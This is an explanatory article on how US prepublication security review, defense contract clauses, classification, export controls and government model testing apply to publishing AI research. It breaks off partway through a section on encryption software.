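# Prepublication security review of AI research in the United States

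## What prepublication review is and which AI research it reaches

In prepublication security review, or prepublication review, a government body or someone acting under its rules examines research before release to decide whether the author may publish it, must change it or must withhold it. Researchers in the United States have no general duty to show the government a paper on artificial intelligence (AI) before publishing it, and no federal agency screens AI papers as a class. But some authors need permission because they accepted defense money on restrictive terms, signed a secrecy agreement, work in a government laboratory or want a patent.

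The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, says its reviewers check whether a text complies with national and departmental policy and whether it contains information that the government protects. Protected information includes classified information, export-controlled information, details that bear on the security of military operations, and "controlled unclassified information", which is unclassified material subject to handling restrictions under a law, regulation or government-wide policy.

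The department considers it "public disclosure" to share a work with even one person who lacks the right clearance and a need to know. Under that definition, an author who emails a draft to an outside colleague or submits it to a conference has disclosed it. The department therefore advises authors to give no copies to publishers or anyone else until the review is complete.

### Neighboring procedures

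Peer reviewers for a journal or conference judge whether a paper's result is correct, new and worth publishing. Security reviewers do not judge scientific merit, so they can block an excellent paper because of a single figure and clear a bad one.

Classification happens before prepublication review. An official with the necessary authority decides that disclosing certain information that the government owns, produces or controls would damage national security, and marks it as classified. The prepublication reviewer then checks a text against classification decisions that others have made. Leaked information stays classified, even after a newspaper publishes it, until the responsible official declassifies it, so an author who must submit work for review may have to cut something that any reader can look up.

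Export rules may require a company or university to get a license before it shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even one working in the next office. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), whether a license is needed depends on the technology, the person's nationality and institution, and the intended use. These rules generally do not cover research that the researchers intend to publish and on which they have accepted no restrictions.

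### Government testing of AI models

Prepublication review is most easily confused with the testing of AI models before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models by agreement with their developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can find out what the underlying system can do.

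Pre-release government testing examines a working AI system, and NIST describes no role for the testers in clearing the developer's papers. A laboratory can complete every test and then publish an account of how it trained the model without any official having read it. The trade press has nonetheless called this testing a security review, as in SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

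President Trump extended model testing in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and electronic eavesdropping, determines which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says officials may not read the section as authority to make developers obtain a license or advance clearance before they build, publish or distribute a new AI model. This restricts only how officials use that section, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies hold under other laws.

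Participation may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but did not name them. Outsiders have had little to check such reports against because the White House finalized the voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

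### Papers, code, weights, data and talks

Model testing and publication overlap when a developer publishes the model itself. Researchers can release a machine learning result as a paper, which explains the method, as code, which lets others run the method, or as a dataset. They can also release a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which let others run the model without repeating the training. Researchers also give talks, where they may reveal more than their slides contain when answering questions.

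How much each form reveals depends on the finding. If the result is a new attack on a cipher, another specialist may need only a few pages of mathematics to reproduce it. If it is a model that finds flaws in software, readers of the paper may still need a great deal of expensive computing to produce a working copy, whereas anyone who obtains the weights has one immediately.

The rules differ in which forms of research they cover. The standard disclosure clause in defense contracts, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of information* (2016), covers unclassified information about the contract "regardless of medium", so it applies to code and slides as well as papers. Executive Order 14409 concerns models, so a release of weights falls within its subject but a paper on its own does not. Under a secrecy order, the government forbids disclosure, in any form, of an invention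 described in a patent application. Permission to release a paper does not automatically extend to the code and data that usually accompany it.

### Who must submit

Whether authors must submit their work for review depends mostly on their relationship with the government. The table shows what is usually required of six hypothetical authors writing about the same machine learning work.

| Author | Route to review | Who decides on release |
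|---|---|---|
| Professor on an ordinary science grant | None in the normal case | The professor |
| University team on a restricted defense contract | Disclosure clause in the contract | The government's contracting officer, in writing |
| National laboratory employee | Terms of employment and the laboratory's release procedure | The laboratory's reviewers, with classification officials where needed |
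| Former intelligence employee | Nondisclosure agreement, binding for life | The former agency's prepublication office |
| Company researcher with no government contract | No duty to submit; export law still applies, and an agency may make an informal request | The company |
| Inventor filing a patent | Invention Secrecy Act | The Commissioner for Patents, on the advice of a defense or other designated agency |

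Professors have the most freedom to publish. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science, told its grantees in 2002 that it had no authority to classify information in the first instance and expected classifiable results only "in very rare instances". For awards issued from January 22, 2026, NSF requires grantees to deposit their papers in a public repository at the time of publication, without the 12-month delay it used to allow, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update*. Grantees who find something sensitive may have to raise it themselves. Under the Department of Energy's *10 CFR*, in a version archived in 2008, recipients who believed that a result might be classifiable were to show it only to the department's Director of Classification and protect it as classified until they had an answer.

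The government does take a security interest in such work, but its growing scrutiny of universities falls largely on people, money and partners. Mayer Brown points to bars on awards to participants in malign foreign talent recruitment programs, compulsory research security training and closer reporting of foreign gifts. NSF also looks for risk in proposals. The University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information* summarizes NSF's draft rules for 2026, which would end its power to return a proposal unreviewed over credible national security concerns and would instead pilot a process for reducing the risk. All these measures apply before or alongside the research, and none requires an official to read the finished paper.

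The second row includes the word "restricted" because the disclosure clause exempts a university team on a defense contract if the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research, meaning basic or applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. Teams without that determination must request approval to publish. There seem to be few of them. The Department of Defense estimates that 280 respondents make about 415 requests a year under the clause, on all subjects, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026). The estimate excludes papers that reach reviewers by other routes, such as those from the department's own staff.

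Former intelligence employees keep the duty to submit their work for review wherever they work next. According to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review*, the duty binds everyone who signed the agency's nondisclosure agreement, including contractors and interns. A mathematician who left an intelligence agency ten years ago and now holds an NSF grant is therefore in two rows of the table, and a paper with five authors may need clearance because of one of them.

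If a company researcher has no government contract or clearance, nothing triggers a review, and the employer decides what to release. The government can then only try to persuade the company to hold work back. The NSA reportedly asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-based cryptography research in 2026, according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has pushed back on such accounts.

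The danger of a finding plays only a small part in whether it is reviewed before publication. Officials reviewing patent applications do start from the invention itself. Elsewhere, a harmless paper by a former intelligence analyst may go through review, while a private laboratory may post a far more sensitive one online without any.

### Why machine learning strains the system

Machine learning researchers commonly post preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, on public servers that make them available within days. The Department of Defense does not promise to finish its reviews in a fixed time or adjust them to a publisher's schedule. How long a review takes depends on the complexity of the subject and how many offices have an interest in it.

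Defense reviewers accept only a full and final text, according to the National Defense University's *What Is Prepublication Review?*, and an author who later makes substantive changes has to submit again. Machine learning papers are seldom final in this sense, because conference referees ask for further experiments and revised preprints follow. Authors may have only a week or so to reply to the referees, and any experiment they add could be a substantive change that sends a cleared paper back for security review.

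Civilian and military users also share the same methods. The Congressional Research Service compares Executive Order 14409's treatment of advanced AI with existing controls on goods that have both civil and military uses, such as sensors, lasers and avionics. The comparison is limited because a regulator can specify the power at which a laser becomes a military concern, but a better way of training neural networks may improve both medical imaging and missile guidance, and the paper describing it need not mention either. The order relies on measurements of what a finished model can do, while a reviewer with only a manuscript has to guess what the method could do.

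Finally, companies now do much of the leading work, largely with their own money. Grant terms and contract clauses give the government a say in research it pays for, but they don't bind a laboratory that works without government funding. This helps to explain why officials have turned to voluntary agreements for models and informal requests for research.

### Who should decide

There are three views on who should make these decisions. Defenders of open publication hold that the government should leave unclassified research alone. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise*, by JASON, a group of scientists who advise federal agencies, supports their case by drawing attention to the "significant negative impacts" of new restrictions on the results of fundamental research. Supporters of government review want officials to see the most dangerous findings before anyone else does. Geo News reported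 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has accepted this position for code-breaking. Others would leave the screening to researchers, companies and conferences, who could delay a paper until the people responsible have fixed the weakness it describes, or publish the paper but share its sensitive code and data only with vetted users.

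## Review required by funding, contract or clearance

The Pentagon has the most elaborate rules of the agencies that review research under a contract, a job or a security clearance. Its central review office, the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR), handles official government papers, the work of defense companies, and books and articles by people who hold or once held clearances, according to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021).

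Two Department of Defense instructions govern most of this work. Instruction 5230.09, *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019), sets out the general policy that officials review official information about military matters, national security or other subjects of significant concern to the department before release. Instruction 5230.29, *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014), sets out the procedure. Both were still on the Department of War's official list of rules, *DoW Issuances*, in September 2026.

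Instruction 5230.09 does not govern disclosures by contractors, who must instead ask permission under their contracts and under separate rules on classified and controlled unclassified information.

### The disclosure clause in defense contracts

For AI researchers outside government, the most important contract term is the disclosure clause, which makes contractors ask before they release unclassified information. It is clause 252.204-7000 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rules. Under the Department of War's 2026 rewrite of the surrounding rules, *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40*, contracting officers insert the clause when the contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public". They decide before there are any results to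 review, so they have reason to include the clause when in doubt.

Contractors need no approval to release information that is already public. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the exemption for fundamental research requires a written determination by the contracting officer. The project must also involve no "covered defense information", and the purchasing office must have negotiated its scope with both the contractor and the researchers.

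That term covers controlled unclassified information that the Department of War supplies for the contract or that the contractor produces under it. It includes technical information that has a military or space use and that officials would not release to everyone. The department counts data sets and source code as technical information, so a collection of labeled radar images could disqualify a project even if the learning method was of only academic interest.

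The Department of Defense decides whether research counts as fundamental largely by which budget pays for it and where the work takes place. It takes its general definition from NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, and adds its own test in *Presentation of DoD-Related Scientific and Technical Papers at Meetings* (2016). Work funded from the "Basic Research" budget counts as fundamental at both universities and companies. Work funded from the "Applied Research" budget counts only if it takes place on a university campus. A company and a group on a university campus could therefore do the same applied machine learning project for the same program, and only the university group would start out free to publish.

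The department can still restrict applied research on campus in "rare and exceptional circumstances", when the work is highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods that are unique and critical to defense. It has to record the restriction in the contract or grant.

Program managers must identify fundamental research before they invite proposals, so the decision that most affects publication comes before the research starts. A professor who first asks whether the work is fundamental research after finishing a paper is probably too late.

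### One paper from draft to clearance

Suppose a company has an applied research contract to train a neural network to recognize vehicles in drone video, and a university group is its subcontractor. The contract includes the disclosure clause, and nobody obtained a determination that any of the work was fundamental research. The researchers want to post a preprint, submit the paper to a conference and release their code.

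A university group whose subcontract restricts the release of information must get written approval before publishing. It can't apply to the contracting officer directly, so it sends its request through the company that holds the main contract. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the request must identify the specific information, the medium and the purpose of the release, and it must arrive at least 10 business days before the planned date. If the request mentions only the paper, the approval won't cover the code. The clause sets no deadline for the contracting officer's reply, and because approval must be in writing, the researchers can't treat silence as approval.

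The government office that sponsors the research then examines the paper. Its staff check for protected information and agreement with policy, and they must also consider what a reader could work out by combining the paper with other public material. For example, a drone's altitude and the width of a car in pixels might each look harmless, but together they could help a reader estimate how sharp the drone's camera is.

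Many papers do not have to go to DOPSR, because the heads of the military services and defense agencies can clear work that does not require its attention. They can delegate this power to the lowest level competent to judge the consequences of release. A paper must go to DOPSR if it could attract national or international interest, or is likely to cause controversy between agencies. It must also go if it contains technical data that may be "militarily critical" and no one has yet decided who may receive the data. The Department of Defense defines militarily critical subjects to include surveillance, reconnaissance, computer security and any other current topic that the head of a service or agency designates. The drone paper easily fits this definition, but a paper by the same team on a general method for training image classifiers might not.

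The request goes to DOPSR on DD Form 1910, which a government employee, not a contractor, must sign. The sponsoring office must submit a technical paper at least 15 working days before it needs an answer. This is longer than the 10 business days' notice in the contract, so a company that gives only the contract's minimum notice is likely to miss its date. Machine learning conferences often require an abstract before the full paper. DOPSR must clear that abstract separately, and the authors must still submit the complete text.

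DOPSR can clear a paper without changes, sometimes on condition that it carries a disclaimer. It can also clear a paper with recommendations, which the authors may ignore, or "as amended", in which case they must make every change the reviewers mark in red or lose the clearance. It can also refuse clearance. The reviewers might well amend the drone paper by deleting the altitude and the name of the camera and suggesting vaguer wording in their place. Because the review also covers policy, they may require changes that have nothing to do with secrets.

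The requester has 60 days to appeal in writing, and the Pentagon's director of administration and management makes the final decision. Because a government office signed the form, the researchers will probably need that office's support. The disclosure clause itself provides no appeal if a contracting officer refuses approval.

After DOPSR clears a paper, the sponsoring office is still responsible for releasing it, and the contractor still needs the contracting officer's written approval. If the contract also requires researchers to submit talks, officials will review the slides and any notes the speaker supplies.

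A company with no defense contract can voluntarily ask the Department of Defense for a similar review. If the department has the resources, it will reply either that it has no objection to public presentation or that presentation would not be in the interest of national security, with reasons. An unfavorable reply is advice and does not legally prevent the author from presenting the work. An AI laboratory worried about one of its findings could use this procedure, although the department wrote it with conference papers in mind.

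### Distribution statements

The Department of Defense can also share research with a limited audience. Technical documents from defense programs carry a distribution statement, a standard line on the cover or first page that limits who may receive them. Instruction 5230.24, *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023), requires the office in charge of the work to choose the statement before anyone distributes the document.

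| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone |
| B | US government agencies |
| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | The Department of Defense only |
| F | Only those whom the responsible defense office approves |

The Defense Technical Information Center (DTIC), which archives the Department of Defense's research, reproduces the official wording of the distribution statements in *Distribution Statements on DoD Technical Information* (2023). Officials have normally used Statement F for classified documents, according to the older definitions in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DoD Distribution Statements Definitions*.

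Only Statement A allows publication, and DOPSR or a public affairs office must review the material before it can carry that statement. For the more restrictive statements, the responsible office gives a reason from a list that includes export control, critical technology, operations security and vulnerability information. An account of how to fool a military image classifier could plausibly fall under vulnerability information.

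The Defense Department's distribution statements apply to software and data sets as well as documents, so officials can treat the parts of a machine learning release differently. They might put Statement A, which allows public release, on a paper and Statement D, which limits distribution to the department and its contractors, on the training data. Any reader could then learn how the method works, but only they could repeat the experiment with the original data.

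Instruction 5230.24 does not cover technical information about cryptography and communications security, or other categories that the NSA director may designate. Defense research on code-breaking is therefore outside the ordinary marking system.

### National laboratories

The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, among them Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Argonne. Universities and companies run all but one of them under contract, so a laboratory scientist who writes about machine learning usually works for a contractor. Each laboratory reviews its own scientists' papers under the department's rules.

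Department of Energy Order 241.1B, on scientific and technical information, requires laboratories to check work for classified information, other controlled information, export restrictions and patent interests before they release it. An author typically submits the finished text through an internal system. A manager approves it, and a trained reviewer known as a derivative classifier compares it with the department's classification guides. If the paper is in a subject area that may be classified, the laboratory's classification officer or a delegate also reads it. Los Alamos gives each paper it clears for public release a number that begins with "LA-UR".

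Each laboratory has its own review forms and timetable. An author can formally challenge a classification decision they believe is wrong, while disputes about unclassified material usually go up through the laboratory's management. Review is probably most burdensome at the laboratories that design nuclear weapons. A neural network that speeds up simulations of fluids under extreme pressure may have civilian uses, but reviewers there must check whether the examples in the paper reveal anything about weapons.

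Universities that do nuclear research for the department can get simpler terms. The Code of Federal Regulations allows a research contract that could produce classified information, but probably won't, to include a special disclosure clause in place of the standard security and classification clauses. The university and the department both record that they expect the work to stay unclassified, and the clause covers what happens if either later expects otherwise.

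### Private writing by current and former defense personnel

People who work or used to work for the Department of Defense must also submit some of their private writing for review. The department's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024), a temporary memorandum, applies to military and civilian personnel and to individuals hired through a contract. They must submit a text if it contains official information and relates to national security, or if their nondisclosure agreement requires review. "Official information" includes anything they learned through their duties or position.

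This definition is hard to apply to researchers because they carry their expertise from one job to the next. Someone who spent five years training models on satellite images for a defense agency and now publishes on image recognition at a company may find it hard to say which ideas came from the old job. The memorandum contains no test for separating them, but it advises authors to submit any text that might contain controlled unclassified information, even when review is not mandatory.

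| | Official technical paper | Private technical paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits it | A government office, on DD Form 1910 | The author in person, without an agent or lawyer |
| Notice required | 15 working days | 20 business days |
| What reviewers check | Security and agreement with policy | Security |
| Who decides an appeal | The director of administration and management | The defense intelligence director for counterintelligence, law enforcement and security |

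Reviewers may require private authors to remove classified information, information protected by statute or regulation, and anything the nondisclosure agreement covers. They may also require them to remove other unclassified information if the department can show an "identifiable and describable risk to national security".

An author who disagrees with a decision can rewrite the disputed passages, request reconsideration from DOPSR within 30 days, or appeal within 60 days. The author must finish the appeal before going to court. The argument that the information is already public is hard to win, because the Department of Defense wants evidence that the government officially released, acknowledged or declassified that specific information. It will not reverse a decision on the basis of a list of publications. A former analyst could therefore lose even after showing that three foreign laboratories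 had posted the same technique.

If a review lasts longer than 120 business days, officials must explain the delay in writing, and more senior officials must approve or justify further delays, but the author still has to wait. In return, the department promises not to take legal or administrative action if someone later finds protected information in a text that went through review in good faith, provided the author made all the required and recommended changes.

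Students and faculty at military colleges have somewhat more freedom. They need clearance to publish coursework, but they do not have to submit it for review if it stays within the college. Under Instruction 5230.09, reviewers should clear work by these students and faculty even if it criticizes official policy, as long as it describes that policy accurately, reveals nothing protected and does not jeopardize the department's interests.

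The department extended the 2024 memorandum once, to November 8, 2026, according to the Department of War's *Directive-Type Memorandums*. It planned to replace the memorandum and both older instructions with a new policy. If the memorandum expires without a replacement, the older instructions would again apply to private authors. Their nondisclosure agreements bind them in either case.

### Intelligence agencies

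Intelligence agencies use their own review offices to enforce the lifelong duty to submit, under a shared rule, Intelligence Community Directive 711 of July 2024. At the Defense Intelligence Agency, current employees have to send drafts over a classified network, which reduces the risk of a leak through the submission itself. Former employees cannot access that network, so the agency gives them a form to return over an unclassified one.

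Justice Department rules, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require people bound by a prepublication agreement to submit covered material for review before discussing it with a publisher or co-author who is not authorized to see it. Machine learning researchers usually write papers together in a shared online document, so a former official bound by such a rule would have to get the relevant material cleared before adding it to the draft. Skipping review is a breach even if the published text contains nothing classified, as the Supreme Court held in *Snepp v. United States* (1980).

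The NSA is part of both the Defense Department and the intelligence community. Under the 2024 memorandum, the NSA's review procedures had to match DOPSR's, including the 20-business-day period for technical papers, and it had to allow appeals to an independent authority. A former NSA mathematician could send a manuscript to either the NSA or DOPSR. In practice, DOPSR would need to consult the NSA about a paper on code-breaking, because few people elsewhere could tell whether a new result resembled secret work.

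It is hard for an agency to refuse a technical manuscript without drawing attention to the sensitive parts. If it asks a mathematician to cut one step of a proof, the request may reveal that the step matters. But if the agency doesn't explain its objection, the author can't easily repair the paper or write a persuasive appeal.

The CIA is independent of the Defense Department and has its own Prepublication Classification Review Board. Former officers must submit any writing that deals with intelligence or draws on classified knowledge, including memoirs and scientific papers. The board can require them to remove classified information but nothing else. It can be stricter with current employees, whose writing also must not interfere with their duties or the agency's work.

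### Grants from civilian agencies

NSF vets the people and partners behind a project, a practice known as research security, but does not review its grantees' papers. In June 2024 it announced its TRUST framework, which guides staff in assessing proposals for national security risks, starting with a pilot on quantum research, according to the Association of American Universities' summary *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026).

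In July 2026, NSF called its existing measures "not sufficient" and announced a stricter policy for fiscal year 2027. The policy will bar grantees from using NSF money for research with organizations that the Department of Defense and other agencies have flagged as security risks, including some Chinese universities, according to *The Week of July 13, 2026* (AIP's FYI, 2026). It will also bar a grant's lead researchers from holding appointments with those organizations or accepting their support.

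The Pentagon has similar rules for the research it funds. In 2023 it introduced risk-based security reviews of fundamental research, which assess the risk of foreign influence on a project, not its results. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), in January 2026 the department prohibited collaboration with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, created a central store of risk reviews and began developing automated tools for vetting and monitoring.

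Vetting can affect what researchers publish even though no one screens the text. A machine learning professor who used NSF money to write a paper with a colleague at a restricted Chinese university could break the new rules even if the result were harmless. Those rules would not stop the professor from publishing a dangerous result with a colleague in Ohio.

Section 10339 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires NSF to plan how it will identify research areas that may involve access to controlled unclassified or classified information. This could eventually lead to special terms for grants in those areas, but the section does not itself require review of papers.

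### Dangerous research in the life sciences

Biology is the field in which civilian agencies have come closest to reviewing papers before publication. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal advisory panel, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* leave key details out of two papers on making bird flu spread between ferrets. The board could not enforce this. It changed its advice in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts, and both journals published the research.

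That same month, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern", meaning life-science research that someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. If a funding agency could not reduce a project's risks in other ways, it could request voluntary redactions to the paper, consider classifying the work, or stop funding the project. None of these options allowed the agency to order changes to an unclassified paper.

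A broader policy, published in May 2024 and due to take effect a year later, required researchers to assess their own projects and a committee at their institution to check the assessment. The funding agency then had to approve a plan for managing the risks. The plan could cover how the researchers communicated their results. The policy encouraged, but did not require, institutions to oversee computational work, including biological AI models, that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

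President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on May 5, 2025, the day before the new policy was due to take effect. He told the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and told agencies to suspend funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so institutions were left working with the existing policy.

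The order defines gain-of-function research as work on an infectious agent or toxin that makes it more harmful or transmissible. A team that trains an AI model on genetic sequences, without handling any organism, does not clearly fall within that definition. Institutions that break the rules risk losing federal life-science grants for up to five years. That penalty gives them a strong reason to be careful about which experiments they allow, but the order does not require anyone to submit a manuscript to the government.

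### The 2026 proposal on grant terms

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed much wider changes to federal grants in 2026. Its draft rule would give political appointees the final say over grant decisions across the government and let them end grants that did not match the administration's priorities. The "pre-issuance" review in the draft takes place before an agency issues a grant and is not a prepublication review of research papers.

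The part that bears directly on publication would stop grantees from using federal funds to pay publishing costs. They could still publish if they found another way to pay or chose an outlet that charged nothing. Machine learning researchers might notice this less than biologists, since they can post preprints for free, whereas many open-access journals charge authors thousands of dollars per article.

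OMB had received nearly 300,000 comments when the comment period closed on July 13. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, had asked for another 90 days and urged OMB to withdraw the parts that would unduly burden research. Democrats on the House and Senate appropriations committees wanted OMB to withdraw the whole proposal, while Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was reportedly organizing a letter in support. OMB wanted the rule to take effect by October 1, but AIP's FYI noted that OMB first had to consider all the substantive comments.

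## Secrecy, export and patent laws that can reach a paper

Federal laws on secrets, exports and patents can apply even to researchers who have no security clearance, defense contract or government job. Whether they apply depends on facts such as who owns the information, who sees it before publication and whether the author has applied for a patent.

### Classification

Officials classify most national security information under Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and the information must fall into one of eight categories, including cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and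 infrastructure. Much AI security research is therefore on subjects that officials could classify if the results were the government's.

The ownership condition protects independent researchers. Suppose the NSA secretly discovers an attack on a cipher, and a professor with no government ties finds the same attack ten years later. The NSA's account stays classified, but the government does not own the professor's work, so on an ordinary reading the order gives officials no power to classify it.

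Federal funding makes the answer less clear. Contractors plainly produce their research for the government, but grantees work on projects they proposed themselves. Even so, the order requires grantees who believe they have produced something that needs classifying to protect it and send it promptly to an agency with authority over the subject, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

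The order also forbids officials to classify basic research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This exemption is more likely to cover a general theorem about neural networks than an attack on a cipher that banks use. Officials must also leave information unclassified if they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, but an author can't enforce that rule in court.

The order's penalties, such as dismissal and loss of access to classified information, apply to government staff, contractors, licensees and grantees. The Justice Department can prosecute other people under criminal statutes. Under section 798 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly publishes classified information about American codes or code-breaking faces up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors probably could not use this section against someone who worked out an attack on a code without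 access to government secrets.

### NSDD-189

NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), also protects federally funded researchers. President Reagan issued it amid concern that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology for military use. The directive cites a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, which found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but little of it through universities and open scientific communication.

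Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification. It must consider whether to classify the research before it awards a grant or contract, and review its awards periodically afterward. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

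Under the directive, an agency that worries about a funded project has little choice but to classify it or let the researchers publish. Classifying it means clearances, secure rooms and probably the loss of any foreign students. The agency is not supposed to call the work "sensitive" and ask for a veto over the paper.

The exception for statutes is broad because it leaves export, patent and nuclear law in force. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, contained a loophole. The directive also covers only federally funded research at colleges, universities and laboratories, so it does not protect an AI company that funds its own research.

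NSDD-189 is presidential policy, not a statute. The White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) describes it as a directive to the heads of executive departments and agencies. A president could replace it without Congress, and a professor would struggle to sue an agency for ignoring it. Later administrations have kept it. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in effect, and Mayer Brown still described it as current in March 2026.

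Congress has been restricting fundamental research through conditions on federal funding. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 barred Pentagon funding for universities that conduct fundamental research in collaboration with certain listed foreign institutions, and the 2026 act continued the restriction, according to the AAU. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both chambers in September 2025, would apply a similar rule to all federal research funding.

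Congress left a stricter proposal out of the 2026 act. According to Mayer Brown, a draft amendment would have required universities doing Pentagon research related to export-controlled items to track the researchers after they left and report any later work with designated foreign organizations. In November 2025 the White House science office asked the public how the government could better protect "sensitive technologies and dual-use research" without overburdening researchers.

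NSDD-189 protects the conduct of research as well as its reporting, and a ban on working with certain collaborators restricts conduct. Congress can impose such a ban because the directive makes an exception for statutes. The Pentagon's January 2026 ban on working with listed Chinese military companies is harder to reconcile with the directive because it came in a memorandum rather than a statute. The department could answer that it is choosing which projects to fund.

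### Export rules for published and fundamental research

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civil and military uses. Under its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover every item in the United States unless an exclusion applies, although many items need a license only for certain destinations or recipients. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison.

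Most papers are exempt because the rules exclude published information. The eCFR's current *§ 734.7 Published* treats information as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The author needs no permission to post it. The exclusion also covers a manuscript sent to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, if the authors intend to make it public once a journal accepts it.

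Officials took the same view in an earlier set of questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). A scientist who planned to publish in a foreign journal needed no license to send the paper abroad, even if its subject was on the control list, because the results would become public anyway. The Pentagon's reviewers, by contrast, treat an email to one outside colleague as a disclosure that needs clearance.

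Under export rules, sharing research with a selected group does not count as publishing it. If a laboratory posts a paper but gives the code only to users it has vetted, the code is not available "without restrictions", and the rules can apply to it. They would generally not apply if the laboratory had posted the code for everyone, so people who try to limit the spread of dangerous code take on a legal burden that those who release it openly avoid.

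A separate exclusion for fundamental research covers results before anyone writes them up. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers research fundamental only if the researchers have accepted no restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons. The research doesn't have to take place at a university, so scientists at a company can qualify if they intend to publish. According to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication counts even if no journal accepts it.

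The exclusion covers the results of research but not controlled material used in it. If a chip company lends a university an unpublished, export-controlled design, the design remains controlled even though the students' own findings are not.

### How a sponsor's veto forfeits the exclusion

Researchers can lose the exclusion by agreeing to certain contract terms. A sponsor may review a draft only to check that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, and may briefly delay the paper to protect patent rights. If the sponsor can refuse permission for other reasons, the researchers are no longer free to publish, and the results become subject to export rules. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the citizenship of the research team.

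Federal scientists and the staff of federally funded research centers do not lose the exclusion when their employers review their papers under an internal release system, but a university scientist would lose it if a sponsor demanded the same power.

The results qualify again once the restriction has expired or the government has approved release. In the earlier example of a university subcontractor working on drone video, export rules could apply to the group's results until the Pentagon cleared the paper. A grant clause does not count as a restriction if it only mentions export law or the government's power to classify information.

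When authors voluntarily submit research for government review, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as intended for publication if they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. A researcher can therefore ask an agency for advice without automatically losing the exclusion. But if the researcher then decides to keep part of the work secret, that part can become subject to export rules.

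### Deemed exports

Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign colleague in the United States can require a license because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A conversation in a laboratory or a look at a screen can count as sharing.

A person is treated as belonging to the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A student who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons under the rules.

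Deemed exports matter to machine learning groups because so many of their students and engineers come from abroad. A professor can discuss the group's work with all of them as long as it is fundamental research. If a sponsor's veto over publication removes that exclusion, the professor may need a license to explain the group's own results to a foreign member. The rules separately exclude what instructors teach in a university's catalog courses and their associated laboratories.

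### Encryption code

The exclusion for published information has an exception for encryption software. BIS puts some software for breaking encryption ("cryptanalytic" software) in the same control category, 5D002, so the exception applies to it too. Published software in that category stays under export rules unless its source code is publicly available and meets a further condition.

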